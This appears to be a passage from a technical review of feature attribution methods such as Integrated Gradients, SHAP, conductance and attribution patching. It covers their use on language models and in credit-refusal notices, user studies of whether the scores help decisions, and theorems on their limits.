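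When many continuations would do, choosing a single output token to explain is arbitrary. Liu and colleagues had a Llama model translate Dante's *Inferno*. For "mondo" it put most of the probability on "world", but for one long phrase its most likely next words each began a different wording. Their method, Fisher Scope, therefore measures how strongly a small change in each input token could shift the whole next-token distribution, in the direction in which the distribution is most sensitive. This takes only one gradient calculation, but the scores don't divide an output among the tokens.

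### SHAP by masking

SHAP treats each token as present or absent. The user removes a token by replacing it with a mask or padding token, or by deleting it, though deletion shifts the position of every later token. The value function v(S) is the logit or log-probability that the model assigns to the original answer when only the tokens in S are present.

Scoring each token with SHAP takes a lot of computation for long prompts. At 100 evaluations per feature, roughly the number used in tests by Fumagalli and colleagues, a 1,000-token prompt needs 100,000 runs of the model. Integrated Gradients with 500 steps needs only 500 gradient calculations. Scoring whole passages instead of tokens makes SHAP practical again, since ten retrieved documents form only 1,024 sets.

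*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compared the methods on DistilBERT as it classified short sentences as positive or negative. The Kernel SHAP scores varied noticeably between runs, while those from Integrated Gradients were stable and picked out words such as "wonderful". This is weak evidence about which method is more accurate, because Kancharla judged the explanations by eye. The greater stability of Integrated Gradients is also expected, because it involves no random sampling.

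### The baseline problem for text

Text has no obvious counterpart to the black image used as a baseline for vision models. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues suggested an embedding of all zeros, which doesn't correspond to any word. The points on the line between that baseline and the prompt's embeddings don't correspond to text either.

Liu and colleagues show how Integrated Gradients can go wrong on a prompt for which Llama 3.2 predicts "liberal". The gradient at the full prompt pointed to the word "Columbia", but Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline gave much of the credit to the first few tokens. The researchers plotted the gradients along the line from the baseline to the prompt and found the cause near the baseline. About 1% of the way along, the input was almost blank, and nearly all of the gradient fell on the earliest positions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to attention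 sinks, the tendency of language models to direct a lot of attention to the first tokens whatever they are. The gradients near the baseline were also large, so this stretch dominated the integral. Further along, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients.

Completeness can't prevent this, because the scores must add up to the change in the logit as the input moves away from zero, even if that change has little to do with why the model chose "liberal". Some of the distortion may also be numerical error. Liu and colleagues used 20 steps, while the 2025 work on refining language models' explanations needed about 500 for Llama models.

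They also ran a removal test on six models. They removed the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens from 1,000 passages and measured the average fall in the log-probability of the correct token, where a larger fall is better. The table shows three of the twelve combinations of model and text:

| Model and text | Replacement | Random tokens | Integrated Gradients | Gradient times input | Fisher Scope |
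|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, stories | Zeros | 0.23 | 0.69 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, stories | Padding | 0.34 | 0.77 | 1.32 | 1.37 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, stories | Zeros | 0.29 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, stories | Padding | 0.54 | 1.80 | 1.81 | 1.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B, translations | Zeros | 0.18 | 1.34 | 1.17 | 1.20 |
| Gemma 3 4B, translations | Padding | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

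Integrated Gradients did much worse than gradient times input on this Llama model and about as well on Qwen. It did clearly better only on Gemma, and that advantage disappeared when padding tokens replaced the zeros. This fits the earlier finding on images that removal tests favour baselines resembling the removal method. How much a zero baseline hurts therefore seems to depend on the model. These results are for the square-root version of the token scores, so they don't show how the usual sums would have done.

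In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) avoid the zero baseline by using Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model. During training, a mask token replaces a random share of the tokens in a text, anywhere from none to all, and the model learns to restore them. The mask's embedding thus comes to mean "no information at this position", so Integrated Gradients can use it as the baseline. Ordinary next-word models have no such token, and Madsen and colleagues argue that zeros and padding are off-distribution inputs for these models.

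This is a better starting point, but in training each position holds either the mask or a real token, never a vector partway between the two, so the claim that the line passes through "states the model was trained on" goes too far. The published formula describes the path of one token at a time. If the whole prompt moves together, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the prompt and its output on a fully masked prompt. If the other tokens stay in place, each score is the effect of masking that one token, and the scores needn't add up to any particular total.

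### From inputs to neurons

The same calculus can divide an output among a network's internal parts. Split the network at one layer, so that F(x) = G(H(x)), where H computes the layer's activations (the numbers that its neurons output) and G is the rest of the network. By the chain rule, the slope of the output with respect to input i is a sum over the neurons. The score of input i therefore splits into one part for each neuron j:

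IG_ij = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂H_j × ∂H_j/∂x_i dα,

with every slope taken at the point a fraction α of the way along the line. Adding these parts over the neurons gives back the ordinary score of input i. Adding them over the inputs instead gives a score for neuron j. The terms (x_i − x′_i) × ∂H_j/∂x_i add up to the rate at which the neuron's activation changes along the line, so the neuron's score is

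∫₀¹ ∂G/∂H_j × dH_j/dα dα.

Kedar Dhamdhere, Mukund Sundararajan and Qiqi Yan introduced this score in 2018 and called it conductance. It is a path method that uses the path the activations follow as the input moves. Lundstrom and colleagues note that this path can turn back, since an activation may rise and then fall. A neuron can therefore get credit even if its activation is the same at both ends of the path.

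A simpler option is to ignore the inputs and apply Integrated Gradients to G, along the straight line between the two sets of activations. Another is a shortcut common in work on language models, which multiplies the neuron's total change by the average slope:

[H_j(x) − H_j(x′)] × ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂H_j dα.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, call the shortcut mathematically incorrect, because it treats the activation as changing at a constant rate.

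To compare them, we can use a layer with two neurons, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) (the running example) and h2 = x2. The rest of the network multiplies h1 by h2. Between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (2, 1), h1 rises from 0 to 2, h2 from 0 to 1, and the output from 0 to 2.

| Method | h1 | h2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients on the activations | 1 | 1 | 2 |
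| Shortcut | 1 | 2/3 | 5/3 |
| One step (attribution patching) | 2 | 2 | 4 |

### Attribution patching

Researchers often use the method in the last row of the table on large models. It builds on a more direct experiment called activation patching. Suppose a model reads "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and predicts "Mary". The researcher also runs the model on a counterfactual prompt with other names, copies one component's activation from that run into the first, and measures how far the logit difference between the two answers falls. The counterfactual prompt acts as the baseline and, unlike a row of zeros, is a real sentence.

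Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one gradient calculation:

[h(prompt) − h(counterfactual)] × slope of the output with respect to h, at the original prompt.

This is the shortcut formula with a single step (m = 1). The only point on the line is then α = 1, which is the prompt itself, so the average slope is the slope at the prompt. Arora and colleagues point out that the method is also the same as gradient times input, with the counterfactual as the reference.

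In the two-neuron example, attribution patching gives each neuron a score of 2. Patching gives the same scores, since setting either neuron to 0 lowers the output from 2 to 0. The estimate is exact here because the output is linear in each neuron when the other is held fixed. In a real network, the estimate can be wrong because, like any single gradient, it reflects only the slope at one point. In language models, one suspected source of error is the softmax function that turns attention scores into weights, because its output barely changes with the scores when one weight is close to 1.

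### Finding circuits

Researchers use these scores to look for circuits, small sets of components that carry out a particular task. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares methods on 12 combinations of model and task. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and the tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and sentences like the one about Mary and John. The benchmark works as follows:

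1. Rank the components by score.
2. Keep the highest-ranked ones and give all the others their activations from the counterfactual prompt.
3. Measure how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains, where 0 is none and 1 is as much as in the full model.
4. Repeat this for circuits of different sizes, from 0.1% of the components to all of them, and take the area under the curve.

A random ranking scores about 0.25. Arora and colleagues tuned and reran the main methods and added a second measure, compactness. It is the share of prompts on which the circuit still prefers the right answer, averaged on a scale that gives small circuits more weight. These are the averages on the validation data when the components are whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the two main parts of each layer:

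| Method | Benchmark score | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Integrated Gradients (shortcut), 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Integrated Gradients (shortcut), 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients (shortcut), 30 steps | 1.29 | 0.46 |
| Conductance, 5 steps | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Activation patching | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Adding steps improves the results up to about ten steps, but not beyond. With ten steps, Integrated Gradients outperforms activation patching, which attribution patching was meant to approximate. One possible reason is that activation patching changes one component at a time, while a circuit test changes many at once. Conductance and the shortcut score about the same, so Arora and colleagues infer that activations change fairly evenly along the line. But with five steps, both do no better than a random ranking on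 some tasks, so their similar scores are weaker evidence for this inference.

Matryoshka attribution learns its scores through training. Each step picks a random circuit size, blends the activations of the lower-ranked components towards their counterfactual values, and adjusts the scores so that the model still gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. Arora and colleagues prove that, with plain gradient descent, the expected scores after one step are essentially Integrated Gradients scores minus their average, with the middle of the path weighted most. Without further training, the method scores 1.33, close to ordinary Integrated Gradients, so the improvement to 2.06 comes from the later steps.

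The lead is much larger when the components are the connections between heads and blocks. On the benchmark's secret test data, Matryoshka attribution averaged 5.6 and the runner-up 1.95. But a score above 1 means that the circuit favors the right answer more strongly than the full model does. The method seems to find which components to remove to boost the answer, rather than how the model produces it. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has no upper limit and that large circuits dominate it. On their validation data for connections, Matryoshka attribution scored 6.59 against 1.56 for five-step Integrated Gradients, but its compactness was lower, at 0.83 against 0.93. Sampling small circuit sizes more often during training closed most of the compactness gap.

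### What completeness still guarantees

Conductance scores add up to the change in the output if every route from the input to the output passes through the scored activations. The attention heads of one layer don't meet this condition, because a transformer, the standard design for language models, also carries each token's vector past them unchanged. The user has to score that bypass too. The scores for two complete layers add up to twice the change, because the whole change passes through each layer. Circuit searches usually rank components from all layers together, so their scores have no single total to be checked against.

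The shortcut fails the check even on a complete layer. In the two-neuron example, the shortcut's total approaches 5/3 instead of 2 as the number of steps grows, so a gap doesn't necessarily mean that more steps are needed.

When the output is a set of activations, there is no single number to divide among the inputs. In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) trace contributions between tokens within a layer of BERT, and divide the distance of each output vector from its baseline value, so completeness holds for that distance. They turn the scores for the attention step and for the MLP step into shares that add up to 1, then multiply the shares along each route. The products add up to 1 even if they are inaccurate, so the researchers compare them with shares computed directly for the whole layer. How closely the two matched depended mainly on the baseline for the attention step. The best baseline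 replaced every token with the one whose output they were explaining, but that token then equals its own baseline and scores zero. They estimate its score separately and rescale the others to restore the total, so the total can no longer be used to check the scores.

The guarantee that contributions add up to the output is strongest when everything after the activations is linear. Just before its output, Steerling-8B rewrites its internal vector as a sum of concept vectors, some with human-readable labels, plus a remainder. Each concept's contribution to a logit is its activation times a fixed weight, so the contributions and the remainder's share add up exactly to the logit, without integrating along a path. These contributions cover only the last stage of the computation and don't show which words in the prompt activated each concept.

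Matryoshka attribution does not satisfy completeness. Its scores rank the components but do not divide the output among them. Adding the same number to every score leaves the ranking and the circuits unchanged, and under plain gradient descent the scores always add up to zero.

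## What are users told that the scores explain, and do the scores help them?

By definition, an Integrated Gradients or SHAP score gives only a feature's share of the change in the output compared with a chosen reference. The methods' creators hoped for more. Lundberg and Lee opened their 2017 paper by saying that interpreting a model's output correctly builds appropriate trust, suggests how to improve the model and "supports understanding of the process being modeled". Sundararajan and colleagues wanted developers to use Integrated Gradients to debug networks and extract rules from them. They also wrote that retina specialists might use the scores to build trust in a network's grades for diabetic retinopathy, settle borderline cases and get ideas for further testing.

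Software documentation makes similar promises today. SHAP's documentation describes it as a way "to explain the output of any machine learning model". According to Captum's *Introduction*, attribution helps developers see which features contribute to an output and troubleshoot unexpected results, and it could give end users better explanations of why they see a particular film recommendation. Sundararajan and colleagues were more cautious, admitting in their conclusion that they had not addressed interactions between features or "the logic employed by the network".

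### What follows from the definitions

The word "explain" covers at least five different claims here. Take the loan applicant whose predicted risk of default is 0.7, compared with an average of 0.2, and suppose that existing debt has a marginal SHAP score of 0.25:

| Claim | For this applicant | Does it follow from the definition? |
|---|---|---|
| How the output divides | Debt accounts for 0.25 of the extra 0.5 | Yes, for the chosen output, reference and method |
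| What the model relies on | The model uses debt | Yes, but a score of zero wouldn't prove the opposite |
| What would change the output | With average debt, the predicted risk would be 0.45 | Only in special cases, such as a linear model |
| What is true of the world | Debt makes people default | No |
| What helps a person decide | Loan officers who see the scores make fewer mistakes | No |

The second claim follows from the dummy property. With Integrated Gradients, baseline SHAP or marginal SHAP, an exact nonzero score proves that the model depends on the feature for some inputs, though perhaps only for inputs that never occur. Conditional SHAP scores don't prove this, because the method can give nonzero scores to features that the model ignores. A score of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature, since both features of an "exclusive or" score zero even though the output depends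 on both.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, makes a much stronger claim about what a model relies on. The method trains a second model, an "inspector", to guess a protected attribute such as gender from people's Shapley values alone. Ferrara writes that if the inspector does better than chance, this proves that the original model treats the groups differently.

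The claim holds under Ferrara's definition of equal treatment, which also rules out indirect dependence through correlated features. A model can fail this definition even if it applies the same rule to every group. Suppose a linear model uses only income, with the same weight for everyone. Each person's score is then a fixed multiple of the gap between their income and the average. If men and women have different incomes, the inspector can partly guess gender from the scores.

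### When the model is right and the advice is wrong

Claims about the world need causal knowledge, and SHAP's own documentation now warns users about this. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription service and trained a tree model to predict who would renew. (Lundberg is one of the co-authors.) Because they wrote the simulation, they knew the true effect of every feature:

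| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP scores | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| More bugs reported | Renewal more likely | None |
| Larger discount | Renewal less likely | Slightly positive |
| More advertising | Renewal more likely | None |
| Stronger economy | Renewal more likely | Positive |

Customers who need the product use it more, so they run into more bugs and also renew more often. Sales staff give the largest discounts to the customers they expect to lose. Advertising spending follows usage and recent upgrades, which do affect renewal. Only the economy varies independently of everything else, so its pattern is the only one a reader can safely interpret as a causal effect.

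The scores correctly describe a model that the company could use to forecast revenue, but a manager who took them as advice would cut discounts and buy more advertising. Dillon and colleagues still recommend SHAP for explaining what a model does, diagnosing problems and "getting stakeholder buy-in". Buy-in is an odd reason to recommend an explanation, since a persuasive chart can win support even if the audience doesn't understand it.

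### From scores to the reasons for a refusal

Lenders have a legal motive to use attribution. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to tell the applicant the specific and principal reasons, at least on request. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

A lender with a complex model can turn SHAP scores into such reasons as follows:

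1. Compute each feature's score for the predicted risk, relative to a reference group of applicants.
2. Keep the features that raised the risk.
3. Combine features that describe the same thing, such as several measures of debt.
4. Report the largest few in standard phrases. The regulation's sample notice includes "Number of recent inquiries on credit bureau report", for example.

Suppose the applicant's scores are 0.25 for debt, 0.15 for recent inquiries, 0.12 for income and −0.02 for time in the current job. The notice would list debt, inquiries and income, in that order. It would leave out the sizes of the scores, the feature that helped the applicant and the group the lender used for comparison.

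The choice of group can change the reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official interpretation of Regulation B, which lets lenders choose their own method and describes two acceptable ones for credit scoring systems. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of applicants who only just passed. For a scorecard, which simply adds up points, the first option gives the same ranking as marginal SHAP with all applicants as the background distribution. The second uses only the applicants near the threshold. In this invented example, the two disagree:

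| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Payment history | 30 | 45 | 45 |

When the applicant is compared with all applicants, the main reason for the denial is income, which has a gap of 20 points, while payment history has a gap of 15. When the comparison is with applicants who just passed, the main reason is payment history, which still has a gap of 15 points, while the gap for income falls to 10. The lender may send a notice giving either reason.

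The official interpretation also requires the reasons to relate to factors that the system actually scored, which is an argument against using conditional SHAP for this purpose. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The notice therefore covers what went into the decision, and it may be little help to someone who wants to know what to change before applying again.

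### What the law requires in late 2026

CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse them from giving specific reasons. It added that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation. The bureau withdrew this circular on May 12, 2025, along with a later one on the sample forms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), but that didn't remove the regulation that requires lenders to give reasons.

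An amended Regulation B took effect on July 21, 2026. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center, describes three major changes, none of which concerns the statement of reasons. Financial Services Perspectives (2026), a law firm's publication, lists changes in the same three areas. In August 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation still contained the section on specific reasons.

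One of the three changes does matter for audits. Under the new rule, the Act does not cover practices that are neutral on their face but harm a protected group. An auditor's finding, using SHAP, that a model relies on gender indirectly through correlated features therefore now carries less weight under this law.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in a case about a customer in Austria who was denied a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the company must explain, in an intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, and that handing over a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that one way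 to comply would be to tell customers how far different data would have changed the result.

That suggestion requires the third claim in the table, which SHAP scores generally don't support. A lender could answer the question more directly by changing the data and running the model again.

### Do people divide credit the way SHAP does?

Lundberg and Lee ran two small studies with online workers. They assumed that a good explanation should match the one given by people who understand the model, so they described simple situations and asked participants to divide the credit.

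In the first study, 30 people considered a sickness score that was 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both and 0 for a patient with neither. When a patient has both, whichever symptom is added first raises the score by 5 and the other lowers it by 3, so each has a SHAP value of 1, the average of the two changes. In the second study, 52 people divided a prize of 5 dollars among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly. The prize depended on the most correct answers by any one man. The SHAP values are 3, 2 and 0, because the first two men split the 4 dollars that either could have won alone, and the first man gets the remaining dollar.

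The participants' most common answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. But the paper reports only the most common answers, so readers can't tell how many people disagreed. Integrated Gradients was not part of the comparison. With a baseline of zero correct answers, it would give all 5 dollars to the first man, because he has the highest result at every point on the line from the baseline to the men's actual results.

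These studies support the idea that Shapley values are a natural way to share credit, but no participant had to make a decision using the scores. The sickness example suggests that people can accept how SHAP shares credit and still draw the wrong conclusion about what to do. A score of 1 for the cough seems to mean that the cough makes the patient's result a little worse, yet curing only the cough would raise the sickness score from 2 to 5.

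### Understanding the scores and liking them

Even people with technical training can misread the scores or trust them too much. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using SHAP or another interpretability tool to look for common problems in a model and its data, then surveyed 197 data scientists. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The tools were newer then, and more data scientists have since learned to use them, so the findings may not describe users today.

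Adding a written explanation can make SHAP charts seem clearer. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) uses a language model to describe SHAP results in words suited to the reader. In a preliminary experiment, one group's average clarity rating rose from 1.55 with SHAP alone to 2.64 with a generic text and 3.28 with a tailored one. Readers with more expertise could interpret the SHAP output unaided and preferred a concise explanation. The ratings measured how clear the explanation seemed, and a fluent but mistaken text could also raise them.

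Much of the other recent evidence also consists of ratings. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten doctors each reviewed three patient cases from a medical risk model. They gave SHAP's global charts an average of 4.5 out of 5, statements about how a change would affect the risk 4.2, and LIME 3.1. The highest-rated charts summarise what matters across all patients, so they can't explain why the model made its prediction for one of them.

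*Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) had ten novices and ten experts try a tool that includes Kernel SHAP, and measured usability and satisfaction. Half of the participants saw three kinds of explanation one after another, and the other half saw them together. Everyone got explanations, so the comparison can't show whether people were better off with them than without.

Asking users whether a tool helps them is a poor substitute for measuring whether it does. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) includes studies in which researchers ask doctors whether they think a tool would make their diagnoses more accurate, and others in which researchers compare the accuracy of diagnoses made with and without support.

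### Do people make better decisions?

To isolate the effect of the scores, a trial has to compare people who see a prediction with people who see the same prediction and its explanation. The model also has to be wrong often enough for human judgement to matter. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) used a task, predicting which students would drop out of university, in which people got slightly less than 70% of the cases right and simple models got more than 95%. The best strategy with such a model would be to copy its answer and ignore the explanation, so the study limited the model's training until it was about as accurate as the people.

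In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation...* (2019), Rory Sayres and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients in a use its developers had proposed, helping doctors to grade diabetic retinopathy. Ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 retinal photographs unaided, with the network's predicted grades, or with both the grades and a heat map. Unaided, they detected 79.4% of cases of moderate or worse disease. The predicted grades raised this to 87.5%, and adding the heat map raised it only slightly further, to 88.7%.

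Most of the benefit therefore came from the prediction. With the heat maps, the doctors graded patients with the disease more accurately than they did unaided, but patients without it less accurately. One plausible reason is that a heat map highlights something even on a healthy retina, and a doctor may mistake the highlighted spots for lesions.

The largest recent test of SHAP had a similar result. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, 37 people, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets on card fraud, credit, income and maternal health. Each case came with a model's risk score. Except in a control condition, participants also saw a chart of the four features with the largest SHAP values and short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". They judged whether the case was a risk, then rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

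The study compared eight versions of SHAP, five of which appear below. For correct decisions and confidence, a number above 1 means higher odds than without an explanation. For clarity, it means higher odds than for the average explanation.

| Version of SHAP | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Clear explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Baseline of average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
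| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Marginal, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |

None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy. Three clearly raised confidence: conditional SHAP, the baseline of average values, and a version that compares each case with a similar one that has the opposite decision. The abstract's claim that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence" is too broad, since marginal SHAP had little effect. The accuracy estimates are imprecise. The highest, 1.19, has a margin of error from about 0.8 to 1.7, so either a modest benefit or a modest harm remains possible.

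The researchers, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Greater confidence without greater accuracy is a reason to worry about this bias, but to demonstrate it, they would have to show that people followed the model's wrong predictions more often when they saw an explanation. The study found that participants were much less likely to be right when the model's score was far from the truth, whichever explanation they saw.

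Technical tests didn't predict which explanations people would find clear or reassuring. For instance, participants were less confident with explanations that concentrate the credit on a few features, though these are supposed to be easier to read. The models in this study were logistic regressions and collections of decision trees, and only a few participants were professionals, so trained analysts working with neural networks might respond differently.

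## Does a high score mean that changing the feature would change the prediction?

In the running example, the scores differ from the effects of removing each feature. The function f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) outputs 2 at (2, 1). Setting x1 to 0 lowers the output by 2, and setting x2 to 0 lowers it by 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives scores of (4/3, 2/3), and baseline SHAP gives (3/2, 1/2).

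No method that satisfies completeness could give scores of 2 and 1 here, because they add up to 3 and removing both features lowers the output by only 2. In the storage-plan version, the bill falls by two dollars if the first department leaves and by one if the second leaves, but the whole bill is only two dollars. One of those dollars disappears whichever department leaves, so the removal effects count it twice, while the scores have to divide it between the departments.

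The effects of removal can also add up to too little. These three functions have an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), and both methods give all of them scores of (1/2, 1/2):

| Function | Drop without x1 | Drop without x2 | Drop without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 × x2 (both needed) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (x1 + x2)/2 (no interaction) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| x1 + x2 − x1x2 (either is enough) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

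So a score of 1/2 is compatible with a removal effect of 1, 1/2 or 0. Baseline SHAP does include the removal effect, because removing a feature from the full input undoes the step that adds it last. But with n features, each comes last in only 1/n of the orders, so with 20 features the removal effect has a weight of only 1/20 in the average.

### Small changes near the input

Users often care about smaller changes, such as whether a slightly higher income would lower an applicant's predicted risk. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that Integrated Gradients and SHAP can do no better than random guessing at such questions. Their result covers any method that is complete, in the usual sense, and linear, in a weaker sense than the linearity axiom. This weaker condition requires only that, when a model is a sum of functions of one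 feature each, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

Suppose a user sees only the scores and wants to know whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the output. Any rule for answering has two success rates, one for models whose output would rise and one for models whose output would fall. These rates add up to 100% for a coin toss (50% and 50%) and for always answering "rise" (100% and 0%). By the theorem, no rule based on complete and linear scores can guarantee a higher total.

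One feature is enough to show why. All three functions below equal 0 at the baseline, x = 0, and 1 at the input, x = 2, so by completeness x scores 1 in each:

| Function | Score of x | Change in output if x rises to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 1 | +0.25 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 0 |
| 2x − 3 × ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | −0.5 |

The general construction works in the same way:

1. Choose a function of one feature that rises near the input and another that falls there.
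2. Adjust both functions further away so that they have the same difference between the input and the baseline. With a background distribution, match the difference from the average instead.
3. Add the same functions of the other features to both, which gives two complete models.

By linearity and completeness, the two models then have identical scores. A rule that uses these scores to predict "rise" with probability p for one model must do so with the same probability for the other, so it is right with probability p on the first model and 1 − p on the second.

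The construction requires models that can behave differently near the input and further away, as ReLU networks easily can. Linear models can't, so if a user knows that the model is linear, dividing a feature's score by the feature's distance from its baseline value gives the exact slope. The baseline also has to lie outside the neighbourhood in question, or there is nowhere to adjust the model. The theorem covers baseline and marginal SHAP. Conditional SHAP isn't linear in the theorem's sense when features are correlated, because it can credit one feature for another feature's function.

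A theorem about guarantees doesn't show how well the scores work on ordinary networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks trained on real data. They used two practical tasks: finding a change that would improve someone's result, and detecting reliance on a spurious feature. Integrated Gradients and SHAP often did little better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely, then answering it by running the model on altered inputs.

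Finding a change that reverses a decision can take only a few dozen trials. If at least 10% of the possible changes to a feature would reverse the decision, 44 random trials will find at least one of them more than 99% of the time. The search becomes harder when only a rare combination of several changes would work.

### What should a refused applicant change?

Lenders often use SHAP to choose the reasons they give for refusing credit, and applicants may take those reasons as advice. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, tested whether the advice would work. They trained models on three public credit datasets and listed the four features with the highest SHAP scores for each refused applicant. They tried every allowed change to each feature on its own. They excluded impossible changes, such as becoming younger, and accounted for automatic consequences, such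 as growing older while building a longer account history.

The table covers everyone each model refused. The first column of percentages is the most that any list of single changes could achieve.

| Dataset and model | One change could reverse the refusal | SHAP's list includes such a feature | Same, after dropping unchangeable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, logistic regression | 41.0% | 22.7% | 29.7% |
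| HELOC, boosted trees | 25.3% | 17.7% | 20.4% |
| German credit, logistic regression | 74.2% | 0.0% | 34.9% |
| German credit, boosted trees | 68.2% | 0.9% | 32.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 72.4% | 53.2% | 66.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit, boosted trees | 76.0% | 56.7% | 69.4% |

SHAP did worst on the German data, where applicants could change only 9 of the 36 features. Dropping the other 27 improved the results a lot, but the lists still missed about half of the people whom a single change could have helped. With logistic regression on the HELOC data, 22% of refused applicants had no way to reverse the decision, but they would still have received a list of four reasons.

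None of these models is a neural network, but the logistic regression results are still informative. Logistic regression is linear in the log odds, so on that scale each marginal SHAP score equals the effect of moving the feature to its average. The lists fail because a large effect on the output may still not cross the approval threshold, or may require a change the applicant can't make.

Cheon and colleagues propose replacing SHAP with a responsiveness score, the share of allowed changes to a feature that would lead to approval. In their example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor is refused. Having two loans or none would lead to approval, but having one would not, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor would lead to approval, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0. The method lists only features that could lead to approval if changed alone, so it gives no list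 to people who would need to change several features or who have no way to get approved.

Applicants need to know how much a feature must change, and in which direction, but even a correct list of features can leave this out. In a version of the data with continuous features, one applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66% but not at 55%. Another, with a monthly income of 4,100, would have been approved only if their income had fallen by at least 581.

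### A score of zero for the deciding feature

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, object to SHAP even as a ranking of importance. Their example has two features, each equal to 0 or 1, with all four inputs equally likely:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At (1, 1), x1 alone fixes the output at 1, so changing x2 makes no difference. SHAP calculates its scores from v(S), the average output over inputs that match (1, 1) on the features in S. Here v(∅) = 3/4, v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 5/4 and v({1, 2}) = 1. Marginal and conditional SHAP agree because the features are independent.

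Adding x1 first raises the average from 3/4 to 1, and adding it second lowers the average from 5/4 to 1. These effects cancel, so x1 scores 0. Adding x2 first raises the average by 1/2 and adding it second does nothing, so x2 scores 1/4. All of x2's score comes from inputs where x1 is 0, although x1 is 1 in the input being explained.

In this example, changing x1 from 1 to 0 raises the output to 3/2, even though x1 has a score of zero. This contradicts a common reading of the scores. Cheon and colleagues, for example, write that a feature with a score of zero can change arbitrarily without changing the prediction.

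The problem extends beyond small tables. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that a feature can have the largest SHAP score and still be irrelevant, meaning that it belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a continuous version of the two-feature example that limits how fast the output can change, and SHAP still gives the deciding feature a score of 0.

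Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but change the value function. The new v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S at their actual values guarantees the same prediction, whatever values the other features take, and 0 otherwise. In the example, v({1}) and v({1, 2}) are 1, while v(∅) and v({2}) are 0, so the corrected scores are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. They prove that a corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The scores also work for categories that have no numerical order.

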